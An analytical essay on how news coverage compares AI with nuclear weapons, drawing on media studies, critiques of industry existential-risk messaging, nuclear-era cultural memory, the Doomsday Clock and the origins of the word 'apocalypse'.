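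A much smaller study does identify a nuclear metaphor. *Cognitive model "AI IS A DANGER"* (Shekhovtseva, Kamyshanchenko and Strakhova, 2025) lists AI IS A NUCLEAR DISASTER among its metaphors. Linguists use capitals like these for an idea that may lie behind many different expressions. The study uses passages from the Guardian and from Inside Higher Ed, a news site about universities. There are about 250 passages according to its English abstract, but about 150 according to its Russian text.

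Shekhovtseva and colleagues support this claim with one example, a man who thought "some version of an AI Fukushima" was almost inevitable in his lifetime. One example shows that the metaphor exists, but not how common it is. Fukushima was also an accident at a power station, and someone can expect an AI Fukushima without expecting human extinction. Shekhovtseva and colleagues say the article's author chose the image to stir readers' emotions, but the author was quoting the man.

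### Evidence that most coverage is calmer

Other researchers have found AI news rather sober. In *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), trained coders read 208 articles about AI from the same three newspapers that Bleich and Star used. Ninety per cent of the articles focused on the present. The most common complaint, in 53% of articles, was that AI had shortcomings. Only a few articles mentioned an existential threat to humanity, and the word "superintelligence" was almost absent. The articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so they are a baseline for the later alarm, not evidence against it.

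João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the releases of both ChatGPT and the statement. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found less hype than critics of the press allege. The papers tended to treat AI as unavoidable while leaving open where it would lead. Yet comparing AI "to nuclear weapons or climate impacts" was a common theme in all three. This is the best evidence that the comparison is popular outside the English-speaking press, but the summary doesn't give a figure for how common it was or separate the nuclear comparisons from the climate ones.

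News organisations also emphasise different AI harms in different countries. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to sort the harms in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. The share covering misuse by malicious people ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia.

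Extinction had no category of its own and fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which also includes chatbots that work badly. Even this broad category appeared in only about a fifth of articles in Israel and the United States, the two countries where it was most common. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news from 27 countries, counted existential risks separately. They ranked fifth of six kinds of risk by amount of coverage, ahead of only environmental risks.

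Allaham and colleagues report that when right-leaning American outlets wrote about the safety of AI systems, they concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about unreliable systems. The researchers illustrate this difference with examples but don't measure how common it is, and outlets they rated as "right" supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles. Overall, those outlets wrote most often about misuse, not extinction, and their articles on misuse included complaints that the government was using AI to "push a leftist agenda".

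Some of the gloom in AI news reflects the negative tone of news in general. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to identify the moral of 8,924 English-language stories about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American stories were more likely to have a cautionary moral, by 15.1 percentage points, but the gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers allowed for how negative each story was in tone. North American papers are more negative overall, and their AI stories were less often negative (about 33%) than a sample of their stories on other subjects (41%).

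### How both pictures can be true

The findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because they describe different years. Vicsek and colleagues' study period ended five months before ChatGPT was released, and Bleich and Star's record for AI came in 2023.

The researchers also sampled different sets of articles. Bleich and Star counted how many articles about the apocalypse mentioned AI, while Vicsek and colleagues counted how many articles about AI mentioned a threat to humanity. In a hypothetical year, a newspaper might publish 1,000 articles about AI, 20 of them apocalyptic, and 15 apocalyptic articles about nuclear war. AI would then be a more common subject of apocalyptic articles than nuclear war, even though 98% of the articles about AI were not apocalyptic.

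Extinction stories can be a small share of AI coverage and still add up to a lot of articles when total coverage grows as fast as it did in early 2023. A casual news reader may see dozens of them in a year. It therefore makes sense to ask for both the share and the number, but most press criticism gives neither.

Only two of these research teams specifically identified nuclear comparisons. Magalhães and Smit found them in three newspapers, and Shekhovtseva and colleagues found one. The rest measured related things, such as apocalyptic words, danger, rivalry, anxiety, categories of harm or the moral of a story. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) analyses English and Spanish news and identifies six main narratives, including "AI versus human" and surveillance, but none is named as nuclear or apocalyptic. A study of main themes can easily miss a comparison that takes up one sentence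 of a long article.

Searching for "AI" near "nuclear" would not solve the problem, because the two words often appear together without any comparison. For example, several outlets reported on an experiment in which AI models played war games and used nuclear weapons. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critic complained that the public had come away believing that the models used them 95% of the time, and pointed out that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear strikes or anything worse in at most 11% of its actions. Whichever figure gives the fairer impression, somebody has to read these stories to see that they describe AI using nuclear weapons rather than liken AI to them.

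### Who brought the comparison into the news

AI appeared beside nuclear war in the British press long before the heads of AI companies signed the 2023 statement. Nerlich searched British newspapers for articles containing both "existential risk" and AI, and found about 200 between 2007 and June 2023. The earliest mostly expressed excitement about new technology. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The centre would study the "four greatest threats" to humanity: AI, climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. Some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies. The 2023 statement put AI on much the same list eleven years later.

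Scientists and philosophers who were good at attracting publicity kept the subject in the news. In May 2014, Stephen Hawking and three colleagues used the release of the film *Transcendence* to argue in The Independent that dismissing very intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history". Musk's tweet about nukes and Bostrom's book followed that summer. The Financial Times was still quoting the tweet in December 2015. OpenAI first appeared in Nerlich's articles that same month, as a non-profit whose founders included Musk.

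These people made different comparisons. Hawking warned that AI could "spell the end of the human race", which is apocalyptic but not nuclear. The computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt, whose view was then fairly uncommon, compared simple programs running on a huge scale to Ebola and HIV, which do great damage without being able to think. Rees became more moderate than his reputation suggests. A few days after the 2023 statement, he wrote that AI posed a "pandemic-scale threat" but would not bring about the death of humanity.

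Geoffrey Hinton joined the list of prominent voices in May 2023, when he left Google, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic followed at the end of that month. On this evidence, the company heads adopted an existing comparison and made it much more newsworthy. But Nerlich's search can't show who first thought of the comparison, because it covers one country and would miss any writer who compared AI with the atomic bomb without using the words "existential risk".

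Policy researchers had also been making the comparison, often more carefully than the press. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that looked to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Many used that history to explain what would fail. The scholars Hatz reviewed tended to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general technology with many uses and not a particular weapon. Popular writers, by contrast, often invoke the Soviet-American arms race.

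By 2026 people with no role in the AI industry were making or repeating the comparison. Christopher Nolan repeated AI researchers' talk of an "Oppenheimer moment", the historian Timothy Garton Ash asked whether the world was heading for an AI Hiroshima, and in October the *Lancet* commission listed the malicious use of AI alongside nuclear war among threats that could end humanity. The comparison had become familiar enough for journalists to cover it as a subject. In March, Matthew Gault, who reports on nuclear weapons, released an episode of his podcast Angry Planet called *The 'AI as Nuclear Weapons' Obsession* (2026). The question in the episode's description is whether building large AI models is really as important as building the atom bomb. The guest, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed the metaphor's uses and limits.

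These examples show that the comparison was still in use in 2026, but they can't show that it was becoming more common, because none of the large counts goes past October 2024.

### Quotation and the reporter's own voice

Much of the alarming language in AI news probably comes from people whom reporters quote. A search for nuclear comparisons doesn't separate these quotes, such as Musk comparing AI to nuclear weapons, from comparisons reporters make themselves. Ryazanov and colleagues found that words for making statements and for leadership became relatively more common in sentences about AI after ChatGPT's launch, which they attribute partly to reporters citing experts, executives and politicians more often. The share of words for warning tripled, and such words usually describe what someone said. Vicsek and colleagues found a similar pattern in extreme optimism before ChatGPT. The optimism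 tended to appear in one or two sentences of an article, and those sentences usually came from someone in the industry with a stake in the product.

Headline writers may state a comparison more strongly than the people in the story did, as some did with the 2023 statement. Someone coding these stories would therefore need to record who makes each comparison and code the headline separately from the article.

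Journalists shape a story partly by choosing whom to quote. Of the 208 articles from one year that Vicsek and colleagues studied, 155 cited someone from a company and eight cited an activist. Journalists sometimes compensated by voicing criticism themselves. Among New York Times articles whose only sources had a stake in the AI product discussed, 38% emphasised its drawbacks, compared with 7% of such articles in The Wall Street Journal.

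Columnists and essayists have more freedom than reporters, and they make some of the most elaborate comparisons. Garton Ash's question about an AI Hiroshima, for example, is his own. Opinion writers also argue with the comparison, sometimes by making another. In Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat*, scholars call the analogy with nuclear war misleadingly simple and propose nuclear winter instead, because they expect AI to disrupt global systems in slow and uncertain ways. A search for nuclear language would count their piece as part of the trend they are criticising. The totals from Bleich and Star and from Ryazanov and colleagues don't separate reporting from opinion, so they don't show which became more alarming.

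### Do the warnings serve the AI companies?

Critics suspect that company heads talk about extinction because it is good for business. The suspected motive is either to advertise, since a product that could destroy the world must be very powerful, or to influence regulation.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, makes the second charge for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that monitors automated decision-making. He contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which in the 1950s responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to enormous future dangers, which makes present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it.

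Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly about timing. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, industry figures began to warn of catastrophe. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the May statement in a speech and praised American companies' voluntary rules seconds later. Within months, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act.

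This makes the charge plausible but falls well short of proving it. Companies have always lobbied against regulation, and they might have succeeded without mentioning extinction. Kayser-Bril has no document in which an executive plans the strategy, and he thinks it more likely that executives noticed the message worked than that they secretly agreed on it. He also wrongly says that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the May statement. A non-profit published it, and they were two of more than 350 signatories. He complains that executives called for a pause in March 2023 and then ignored it. That is a fair criticism of Musk, but few people from the leading AI companies had signed the letter calling for it.

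Kayser-Bril's best point may be that the nuclear power industry, though familiar with catastrophic risk, always played it down. He takes this to show that the AI companies' trick of advertising a catastrophe is new. It could equally suggest that such advertising is usually bad for business, so some of these executives may believe what they say. Before ChatGPT, companies did seem to prefer praise. Vicsek and colleagues found that 71% of articles citing only people with a stake in the product mainly stressed its benefits, compared with 12% of articles citing no such people.

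Magalhães instead argues that journalists served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who want to resist it. This criticism doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A comparison with nuclear weapons could support either the view that AI is inevitable or the case for resisting it, since governments have both built nuclear weapons and agreed to limit them.

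The coverage also has simpler explanations. Matthew Hutson remarks in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that people are more inclined to engage with threatening news. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* mentions the old newsroom rule "if it bleeds, it leads" when discussing Nirit Weiss-Blatt's work on what she calls the AI panic. Editors who want readers have a reason to print warnings of extinction, whoever issues them. Experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reported by SciTechDaily, suggest that such warnings don't make the public forget present harms, though the effect on legislators, who have limited time, may be different.

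The main reply to the charge is that many of the people giving these warnings do not work for AI companies. Rees, Hawking and Bostrom gave theirs before OpenAI existed, and Hinton left Google before giving his. They may have other interests, since academics who study a danger gain grants, book sales and invitations when people take it seriously. The same is true of researchers who study climate change or earthquakes, and few people consider that a reason to ignore them.

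Some people who warn about AI also ask for measures that AI companies have little reason to want. Russell wants AI systems to require licences. The signatories of the March 2023 letter asked for a pause in training, but the companies carried on. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known people warning about extinction, was appointed in October 2024 to chair a working group on the European Commission's code of practice for AI. His appointment supports the critics' view that such warnings can bring influence over regulation, though here the influence went to a university scientist helping to write rules for the companies.

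Musk is the hardest person to classify. He warned about AI in 2014 and called for regulation, yet helped found OpenAI the following year. In 2017 he started Neuralink, which makes devices to connect brains to computers. A newspaper in Nerlich's survey quoted his reason: "Existential risk is too high not to." The danger was now part of his case for a product, much as the critics say. But he had been talking about it for three years by then, and someone can sincerely fear a danger while selling a remedy for it.

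## What do readers remember about nuclear weapons?

In August 1945, the United States dropped the only two nuclear weapons ever used in war, and few people alive today remember the bombings. Most readers who see AI described as "on par with nukes" know about nuclear weapons from films, school and earlier news.

Occasionally a reader reports what came to mind. Neil Steinberg, a Chicago Sun-Times columnist, asked Google's chatbot Gemini how AI would kill everyone. It replied that the scenarios people worry about don't generally look like *The Terminator* or a sudden nuclear strike. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, Steinberg wrote that a strike was "the precise scenario that first came to my mind", and imagined a jealous doorbell camera ordering one against a rival camera across the street. He was joking, and the chatbot had just mentioned nuclear strikes, but he was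 describing his own thoughts rather than guessing at other people's.

### Stories and the outlines behind them

In *Nuclear fear and anxiety*, the anthropologist James Wertsch (2025) tries to work out what makes up people's pictures of nuclear war. He distinguishes specific narratives from schematic narrative templates. A specific narrative has names, dates and places. His example is the standard Russian account of the Second World War, in which Germany attacks in June 1941 and the Red Army suffers terrible losses, then wins at Stalingrad and Kursk and takes Berlin.

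A template is the outline that people retain after hearing many such stories. In the Russian one, the country is living peacefully when a foreign enemy attacks without provocation. Russia nearly loses everything, then drives the enemy out, heroically and alone. The same outline fits stories about the Mongols, the Poles and Napoleon. Schools don't teach it as an outline, and people use it without noticing, so it resembles implicit collective memory. Researchers infer templates from patterns in what people say and write, so a template is a hypothesis about how people think.

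Wertsch sorts films and television about nuclear war into three templates according to how they end, because audiences learn from the ending what the earlier events meant.

The first is destruction, judgement and renewal, which he traces to the Book of Revelation. In *The Day After*, a 1983 television film, Soviet missiles hit Kansas and Missouri. A hospital runs out of supplies, and its leading doctor is dying of radiation sickness. But the president promises help over the radio, and a patient gives birth to a healthy baby. About 100 million Americans watched the film. According to Wertsch, Ronald Reagan said it contributed to his decision to negotiate with the Soviet Union.

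Someone who applied this template to AI would expect a terrible disaster with survivors who might build a wiser society, so preparing for it would make sense. One of Steinberg's neighbours, worried about AI, is storing freeze-dried food. This puzzled Steinberg, because AI isn't going to eat all the food, but it makes more sense if the neighbour is imagining a disaster like those in nuclear war films.

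The second template ends in human extinction. In *On the Beach* (1959), a submarine crew based in Australia follows a faint radio signal to California, looking for survivors, and finds a telegraph key attached to a window shade blowing in the wind. The crew and the Australians, who escaped the war itself, wait for the radiation to reach them. If an AI disaster followed this story, neither stockpiling supplies nor staying out of the race would protect anyone, and the only useful thing to do would be to prevent it.

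Stories without survivors are rare, Wertsch says, because audiences find them depressing and because a plot needs people. He quotes Stephen King: "No survivors, no story, am I right?" The signatories of the 2023 statement about AI warned of extinction, an ending readers have seen in few stories. Readers who rely on nuclear films to picture that outcome may well imagine survivors.

In the third template, people survive but civilisation never recovers. The television series *Fallout* (2024) takes place more than 200 years after a nuclear war. Armed groups fight over the ruins of Los Angeles. A company called Vault-Tec runs comfortable underground shelters, and its leaders consider setting off more bombs to stay in power. An AI disaster that followed this template would still be existential, because the collapse is permanent. Its villain would also be a corporation, which may appeal to readers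 who already distrust technology companies.

Wertsch chose films that illustrated each template clearly, so his examples can't show how common each one is, and he didn't study viewers. He thinks most people have one rather vague fear of nuclear war, not three separate fears that match the templates, and would consider the distinctions hair-splitting. In the 1964 film *Fail Safe*, a strategist at a dinner party insists on the difference between 60 million dead and 100 million, and another guest finds the calculation repellent. If Wertsch is right, many readers will take a comparison with nuclear war to mean little more than "extremely bad".

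### When the bomb came to mean extinction

In *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, the philosopher and historian Émile Torres (2023) found almost no references to human extinction in writing about the atomic bomb before 1954, and a great many afterwards. Torres had once made the natural assumption that people began to fear extinction as soon as they heard about Hiroshima.

Early commentators mostly saw the atomic bomb as a far bigger weapon for countries to use against each other, although the language of the time was apocalyptic. Newsreels quoted witnesses who called Hiroshima "Doomsday itself". The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote in August 1945 that mankind might "all perish", but the worst outcome he went on to describe was a world of small farming communities, as in the Dark Ages. An American army lieutenant told an Ohio newspaper in 1946 that soldiers in the war after the next one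 would be using spears. Both men described a collapse of civilisation that some people would survive.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Physicists had expected a yield of about six megatons, but it was about 15. Radioactive coral dust fell over roughly 7,000 square miles of ocean and onto a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The crew fell ill that evening, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, later died. Scientists found traces of the fallout in India, Australia, the United States and Europe.

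After that, being far from the target no longer guaranteed safety. Two days before Christmas, Russell told a BBC audience of six or seven million that a war with hydrogen bombs might bring "universal death". The following year, he and Albert Einstein repeated the phrase in a manifesto that hundreds of newspapers carried. In 1959 the critic Kenneth Tynan proposed the word "omnicide" for the new crime of murdering everyone.

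*Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026) describes an "existential mood", the set of answers that people in a period take for granted about whether humanity could die out, how, and how soon. For most of Western history, according to Torres, nearly everyone thought humanity was indestructible. The hydrogen bomb made people familiar with the idea that humans could destroy themselves with their own technology. People who warn of extinction from AI don't have to argue for that idea, which helps to explain why nuclear weapons are such a convenient comparison. Torres' evidence comes from philosophers, scientists and journalists, so it shows when views changed in published writing. Ordinary people may have feared extinction earlier, or never thought about it at all.

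The familiar idea that nuclear war would cause human extinction may be inaccurate. Torres says the most recent studies suggest that even an all-out nuclear war would leave survivors, and suspects that warnings about AI make the same mistake. The *Lancet* commission, however, considers extinction by nuclear war possible.

### Different events, different lessons

"Nuclear" can bring to mind quite different events, and a reader who applies them to AI could draw almost opposite conclusions.

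The US government deliberately used a new weapon on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A reader who thinks of those bombings will probably worry about who controls AI and what they intend to do with it. The Castle Bravo test is closer to the fear of losing control of AI, because its designers meant no harm to the fishermen exposed to its fallout but had underestimated the bomb's yield by more than half.

In 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba before their leaders negotiated a way out. Some people remember the Cuban missile crisis as proof that leaders come to their senses in time, while others remember it as luck. A reminder of the crisis could therefore make a reader either calmer or more anxious about AI.

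Deterrence is the idea that neither side will attack because the other could strike back. Applied to AI, it suggests that a country is safest when its systems match those of its rivals, which is an argument for racing. Wertsch describes the same situation less comfortingly, as two enemies standing knee-deep in gasoline, each threatening to strike a match.

Nuclear winter came to public attention in the 1980s, almost 40 years after the first atomic bombs, when researchers warned that soot from burning cities could block sunlight and cause years of famine. Readers who know this history may conclude that a technology can have deadly effects its inventors didn't foresee. Stuart Russell made roughly the same point with his remark about chimpanzees.

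Reactor accidents such as Chernobyl and Fukushima suggest more ordinary remedies, including better design, inspection and evacuation plans. These accidents have little to do with weapons, but Wertsch notes that the public often treats nuclear power and nuclear weapons as parts of one large threat. Researchers have also combined the two in a questionnaire on nuclear attitudes.

Some of these memories may be more reassuring than the people who invoke them intend. The historian Adam Tooze, like Gibbons, doubts that the Manhattan Project is a good model for AI. But in *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) also says that everyone knows how the arms race ended: the two sides managed it, and the West won the Cold War. He argues that people who reach for history in uncertain times usually choose stories with comforting conclusions, and that leaving the conclusion unspoken makes it more consoling.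 He offers no evidence about readers, but his argument suggests that a nuclear comparison need not be frightening, since every reader lives in a world that has so far survived the bomb.

### How nuclear fear rises and fades

Nuclear fear has risen and fallen for 80 years. *Under the cloud of doom* (Moreno Palomero, 2014), a study of how American newspapers wrote about the atom, divides the years from 1945 to 1991 into five periods. The first was largely one of pride. William Laurence of the New York Times, who had been the Manhattan Project's official journalist, wrote about the bomb in almost religious language. One exception was a London Daily Express report from Hiroshima, a month after the bombing, that people were dying from an "atomic plague". Anxiety took hold between 1953 and 1962, eased from 1963 to 1979, and returned in the 1980s.

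Wertsch gives a similar chronology, in which public anxiety spiked during the Cuban crisis and peaked again when the superpowers stationed medium-range missiles in Europe. Anxiety returned in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. Traffic to NUKEMAP, a website that shows what a nuclear explosion would do to a chosen place, rose to 20 times its normal level and repeatedly crashed the site.

For *Apocalypse now or later?*, Lauriola, Di Cicco and Savadori (2024) collected headlines about the war in Ukraine from 22 Italian news outlets in three 15-day periods. They found 921 in the period ending in mid-March 2022, 355 in the first half of May and 127 in the first half of July. Words expressing fear were about twice as common in the March headlines as in the later ones, and words expressing joy were about half as common.

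At the end of each period they surveyed the same group of Italians, 397 people at first and 383 by July. They measured three things on seven-point scales:

- worry, with questions such as how afraid people were that a nuclear world war would break out
- perceived probability, including how likely people would think such a war if they analysed the facts coldly, like a military analyst
- the feelings people had when they thought about a thermonuclear war, from extremely negative to extremely positive.

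Worry dropped sharply between March and May and then more slowly, much like the fear in the headlines. Perceived probability fell steadily, as did the number of headlines. People's feelings about the idea of nuclear war hardly changed. The downward trend was about five times as steep for worry and perceived probability (coefficient 0.47 for each) as for these feelings (0.09).

Lauriola and his colleagues suggest that the calmer news may have helped reduce people's fear. But with only three points in time, almost any two declining trends would appear to match. Official nuclear threats also weakened over these months, so journalists and the public could both have been responding to events. The researchers asked people how much news they watched, but they didn't test in their models whether those who watched less also worried less. They also searched for headlines about the war in general, many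 of which had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

The participants were also young, with an average age of 28. Women and older people were more worried at the start. According to the study's summary, both groups resisted change, but the results show this only for older people, whose worry faded more slowly. Women's worry fell faster than men's.

The most interesting result for comparisons with AI is that the Italians found the thought of nuclear war nearly as unpleasant in July as before, even though they now thought it less likely. (Nearly everyone had chosen answers at the negative end of the scale, which may have left less room for change.) If this pattern holds more widely, a journalist who compares AI with nuclear war is comparing it with something readers dread even when they don't expect it to happen. They could accept the comparison completely and still think an AI catastrophe improbable.

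### Those who remember the Cold War

A reader who was ten during the Cuban missile crisis is about 74 in 2026, and one who was ten when the Soviet Union broke up is about 45. Many American children in the early Cold War practised "duck and cover" at school, crouching under their desks in case of a nuclear attack. Younger readers know about these drills, if at all, from films.

Lytle and Karl (2020), in *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior*, surveyed 2,050 Americans in spring 2018 and another 1,479 that summer. They asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to be affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetime. The average answer was about 44 both times, and the most common was 50. Earlier studies, from 1945 to the mid-1980s, found that people put the risk of nuclear war between about one in three and even odds. People's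 estimates have therefore changed little, even as their anxiety has risen and fallen. These estimates may not mean much, since someone who has never thought about the question could easily choose 50.

Young people gave higher estimates. Other things being equal, the researchers' model predicts an answer of 50 for an 18-year-old and 33 for an 80-year-old. But "in your lifetime" means perhaps 60 years for the 18-year-old and ten for the 80-year-old, so the higher estimates don't show that the young are more afraid. Taken literally, the 80-year-old's answer implies a yearly risk more than three times as high. Lytle and Karl expected this effect, though they also thought that people who had lived through the Cold War without an attack might consider one less likely now.

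Lytle and Karl cite a 2017 Pew Research Center poll in which 78% of Americans aged 50 and over were very concerned about North Korea having nuclear weapons, compared with 42% of those under 30. A headline about AI and the bomb may therefore mean more to older readers than to younger ones, though neither study asked about AI.

People who used news media on more days of the week gave considerably higher estimates of nuclear risk, but those who said they followed current events closely gave slightly lower ones. Frequent alarming headlines might raise people's estimates, and background knowledge might lower them. Or anxious people may simply check the news more often.

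### The same bombs in different countries

Memories of nuclear weapons also differ by country. According to Wertsch, the standard American account is that President Truman dropped the bombs to end the war with Japan, while the standard Russian account is that he did it to intimidate Stalin. Historians can find plenty of evidence for either, and Wertsch uses the dispute to show that facts alone often can't settle which story people tell. An American who hears that the United States must build powerful AI first may think of a terrible weapon that brought peace, while a Russian may take it as a plan for domination.

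Both accounts focus on statesmen and mostly leave out the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In Japan the bombings happened to people's own families and cities, and nine years later the crew of the *Lucky Dragon* became victims of a peacetime test. When Timothy Garton Ash asks whether the world is heading for an AI Hiroshima, a Japanese reader has more reason to imagine being one of its victims. These are national stories, and many Americans reject theirs.

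### The mushroom cloud

The mushroom cloud is probably the best-known image of nuclear weapons. American airmen took the most famous photographs of the clouds over Hiroshima and Nagasaki, from too far away for any people to be visible. The image therefore conveys the enormous power of the bombs but very little of the suffering they caused.

A mushroom cloud doesn't show how much nuclear weapons differ in power. Torres writes that if the largest hydrogen bomb ever tested were as tall as Mount Everest, the Hiroshima bomb would stand just under nine feet. Both produced mushroom clouds, so a reader who sees one beside a story about AI can't tell whether to think of a ruined city or the end of humanity.

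Journalists can evoke the mushroom cloud in words. A 2026 Chinese news report from 凤凰网 is headlined *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* ("Only 85 seconds from 'extinction'! Doomsday Clock expert warns: AI is the atomic bomb of our era"). It opens with scientists unlocking Pandora's box and the mushroom clouds over Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It says the world learned then that humanity could destroy itself, though Torres' evidence suggests that people learned this nine years later. The report then moves to the Doomsday Clock and from there to AI.

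The expert is Daniel Holz, a physicist at the University of Chicago who works with the clock's keepers. In the article, he calls AI an extremely urgent threat and says that, like atomic power once was, it is a new and extraordinarily powerful technology. His comparison is strong, but the headline is stronger. Chinese readers may also bring their own memories to it, since the United States dropped the bombs on Japan while Japan was occupying much of China.

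### The Doomsday Clock

Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in Chicago in 1945. Two years later they introduced the Doomsday Clock, set at seven minutes to midnight, to show how close they thought the world was to catastrophe. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) reports that the Bulletin moved the clock from 89 seconds to 85 on 27 January 2026, the closest to midnight it has ever been. The clock displayed with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* issue (2026) was also at 85 seconds.

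The Doomsday Clock began as a warning about nuclear weapons, but it now also covers climate change, biological threats and AI. Its keepers describe all of them in dramatic language. Their 2026 statement, quoted by Common Dreams (2026), lists nuclear war, climate change, the misuse of biotechnology and "the potential threat of artificial intelligence, and other apocalyptic dangers".

The technology section of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) describes concrete risks from AI, including chatbots that make things up, the possible design of new pathogens, and deepfakes and disinformation that make other threats harder to deal with. It also warns against relying on AI in the systems that advise commanders on using nuclear weapons, even if a human makes the final decision. It doesn't mention an AI system escaping human control.

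PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight amid threats from AI, climate change* (2026) names AI first, ahead of nuclear war, and says the clock rates "how close humanity is from ending". UChicago News gives a much milder description, the time left to avert "global catastrophe". No one can tell from the clock how much of its four-second change was due to AI. A committee sets the clock by judgement, and 85 seconds doesn't correspond to any probability.

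Wertsch sees the Doomsday Clock as part of a campaign to keep the public anxious enough about nuclear weapons to demand action. That is a reasonable aim for an organisation that believes the danger is real, but it makes the clock a poor measure of how frightened people are. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the clock, says half of its audience is under 35. For many of them, the clock may be one of the few pieces of Cold War culture they encounter as current news, and AI is already among the threats it covers.

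The Bulletin's magazine connects AI and nuclear weapons in other ways. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that existing AI systems could speed up a crisis and flood leaders with information. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026), in *AI for peace*, report on a July meeting of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders at the Vatican, where participants called for an end to the nuclear and AI arms races. A regular reader will often see AI and nuclear weapons discussed together, sometimes because they are being compared and sometimes because AI might set off a nuclear war.

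### Oppenheimer and his "moment"

Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* came out in July 2023, less than two months after the statement on AI risk. It tells the story of the bomb through one physicist's ambition and regret. Hallgren (2025) points out in *Destroyer of Worlds* that the film never shows the Japanese victims. It comes closest in a scene where Oppenheimer announces the bombing to a cheering crowd at Los Alamos and imagines the skin peeling from his colleagues' faces. Many critics called the omission erasure, while a few praised Nolan for refusing to re-enact Japanese suffering.

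Hallgren argues that telling a story of mass violence through one man's torment encourages a vague moral ambivalence, in which audiences dwell on how hard the decision was. Hallgren analysed the film and its press coverage but did not study audiences, and some viewers surely came away with firm opinions about the bomb. But a reader who applied this version of the story to AI would pay more attention to the consciences of people like Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton than to the people their technology might harm.

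The phrase "Oppenheimer moment" became a convenient label for the present state of AI. Afifi-Sabet reported Nolan's remark about it as a "quote of the day" on 31 July 2026, three years after *Oppenheimer* came out, when Nolan had a new film to promote.

People who compare AI to Oppenheimer or his project do not all have the same moment in mind. TechRadar's summary refers to the early work on fission, before anyone had a bomb. In *Oppenheimer, Inc*, Galloway (2026) chooses 1946, after the bombings. Writing about the panic that followed a young researcher's resignation from an AI company, he asks whether Americans would have let Oppenheimer raise venture capital and sell nuclear weapons to Procter & Gamble. He objects that a few companies collect the profits from AI while the public bears the risks, and he does not discuss anyone's guilt.

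An opinion piece in Common Dreams on 4 December 2026 draws another lesson from the Manhattan Project, that scientists have considerable power over what they build and a moral duty to use it. A reader who remembers the regretful old man in Nolan's film might instead conclude that scientists realise too late what they have built, and that nobody listens to them when they do.

The regret associated with Oppenheimer comes partly from later recollection. In its 2023 press release, the Center for AI Safety quoted his line about knowing "the world would not be the same". He said it in a television documentary broadcast in 1965, recalling the first test of the bomb twenty years earlier.

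## What does apocalyptic language call to mind?

In the same broadcast, Oppenheimer recalled a line of Hindu scripture, "Now I am become Death, the destroyer of worlds." Journalists who write about an "AI apocalypse" also borrow from scripture, though "apocalypse" comes from a Greek word for uncovering that had everyday uses first. Plato used the verb for a doctor asking a patient to undress, according to The Conversation's *How ‘apocalypse’ became a secular as well as religious idea*. New Testament authors used the noun for the revelation of God's plan, and it is the first word of the Book of Revelation in Greek.

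### The end of the world in ancient books

In 1979 John Collins published a scholarly working group's definition of the ancient books known as apocalypses. Just, a Jesuit scholar, reproduces the definition, which describes an apocalypse as a story in which an otherworldly being gives a human a revelation about salvation at the end of time and about "another, supernatural world". Other scholars later suggested adding that an apocalypse is meant to explain its audience's present troubles and to use divine authority to influence how they behave.

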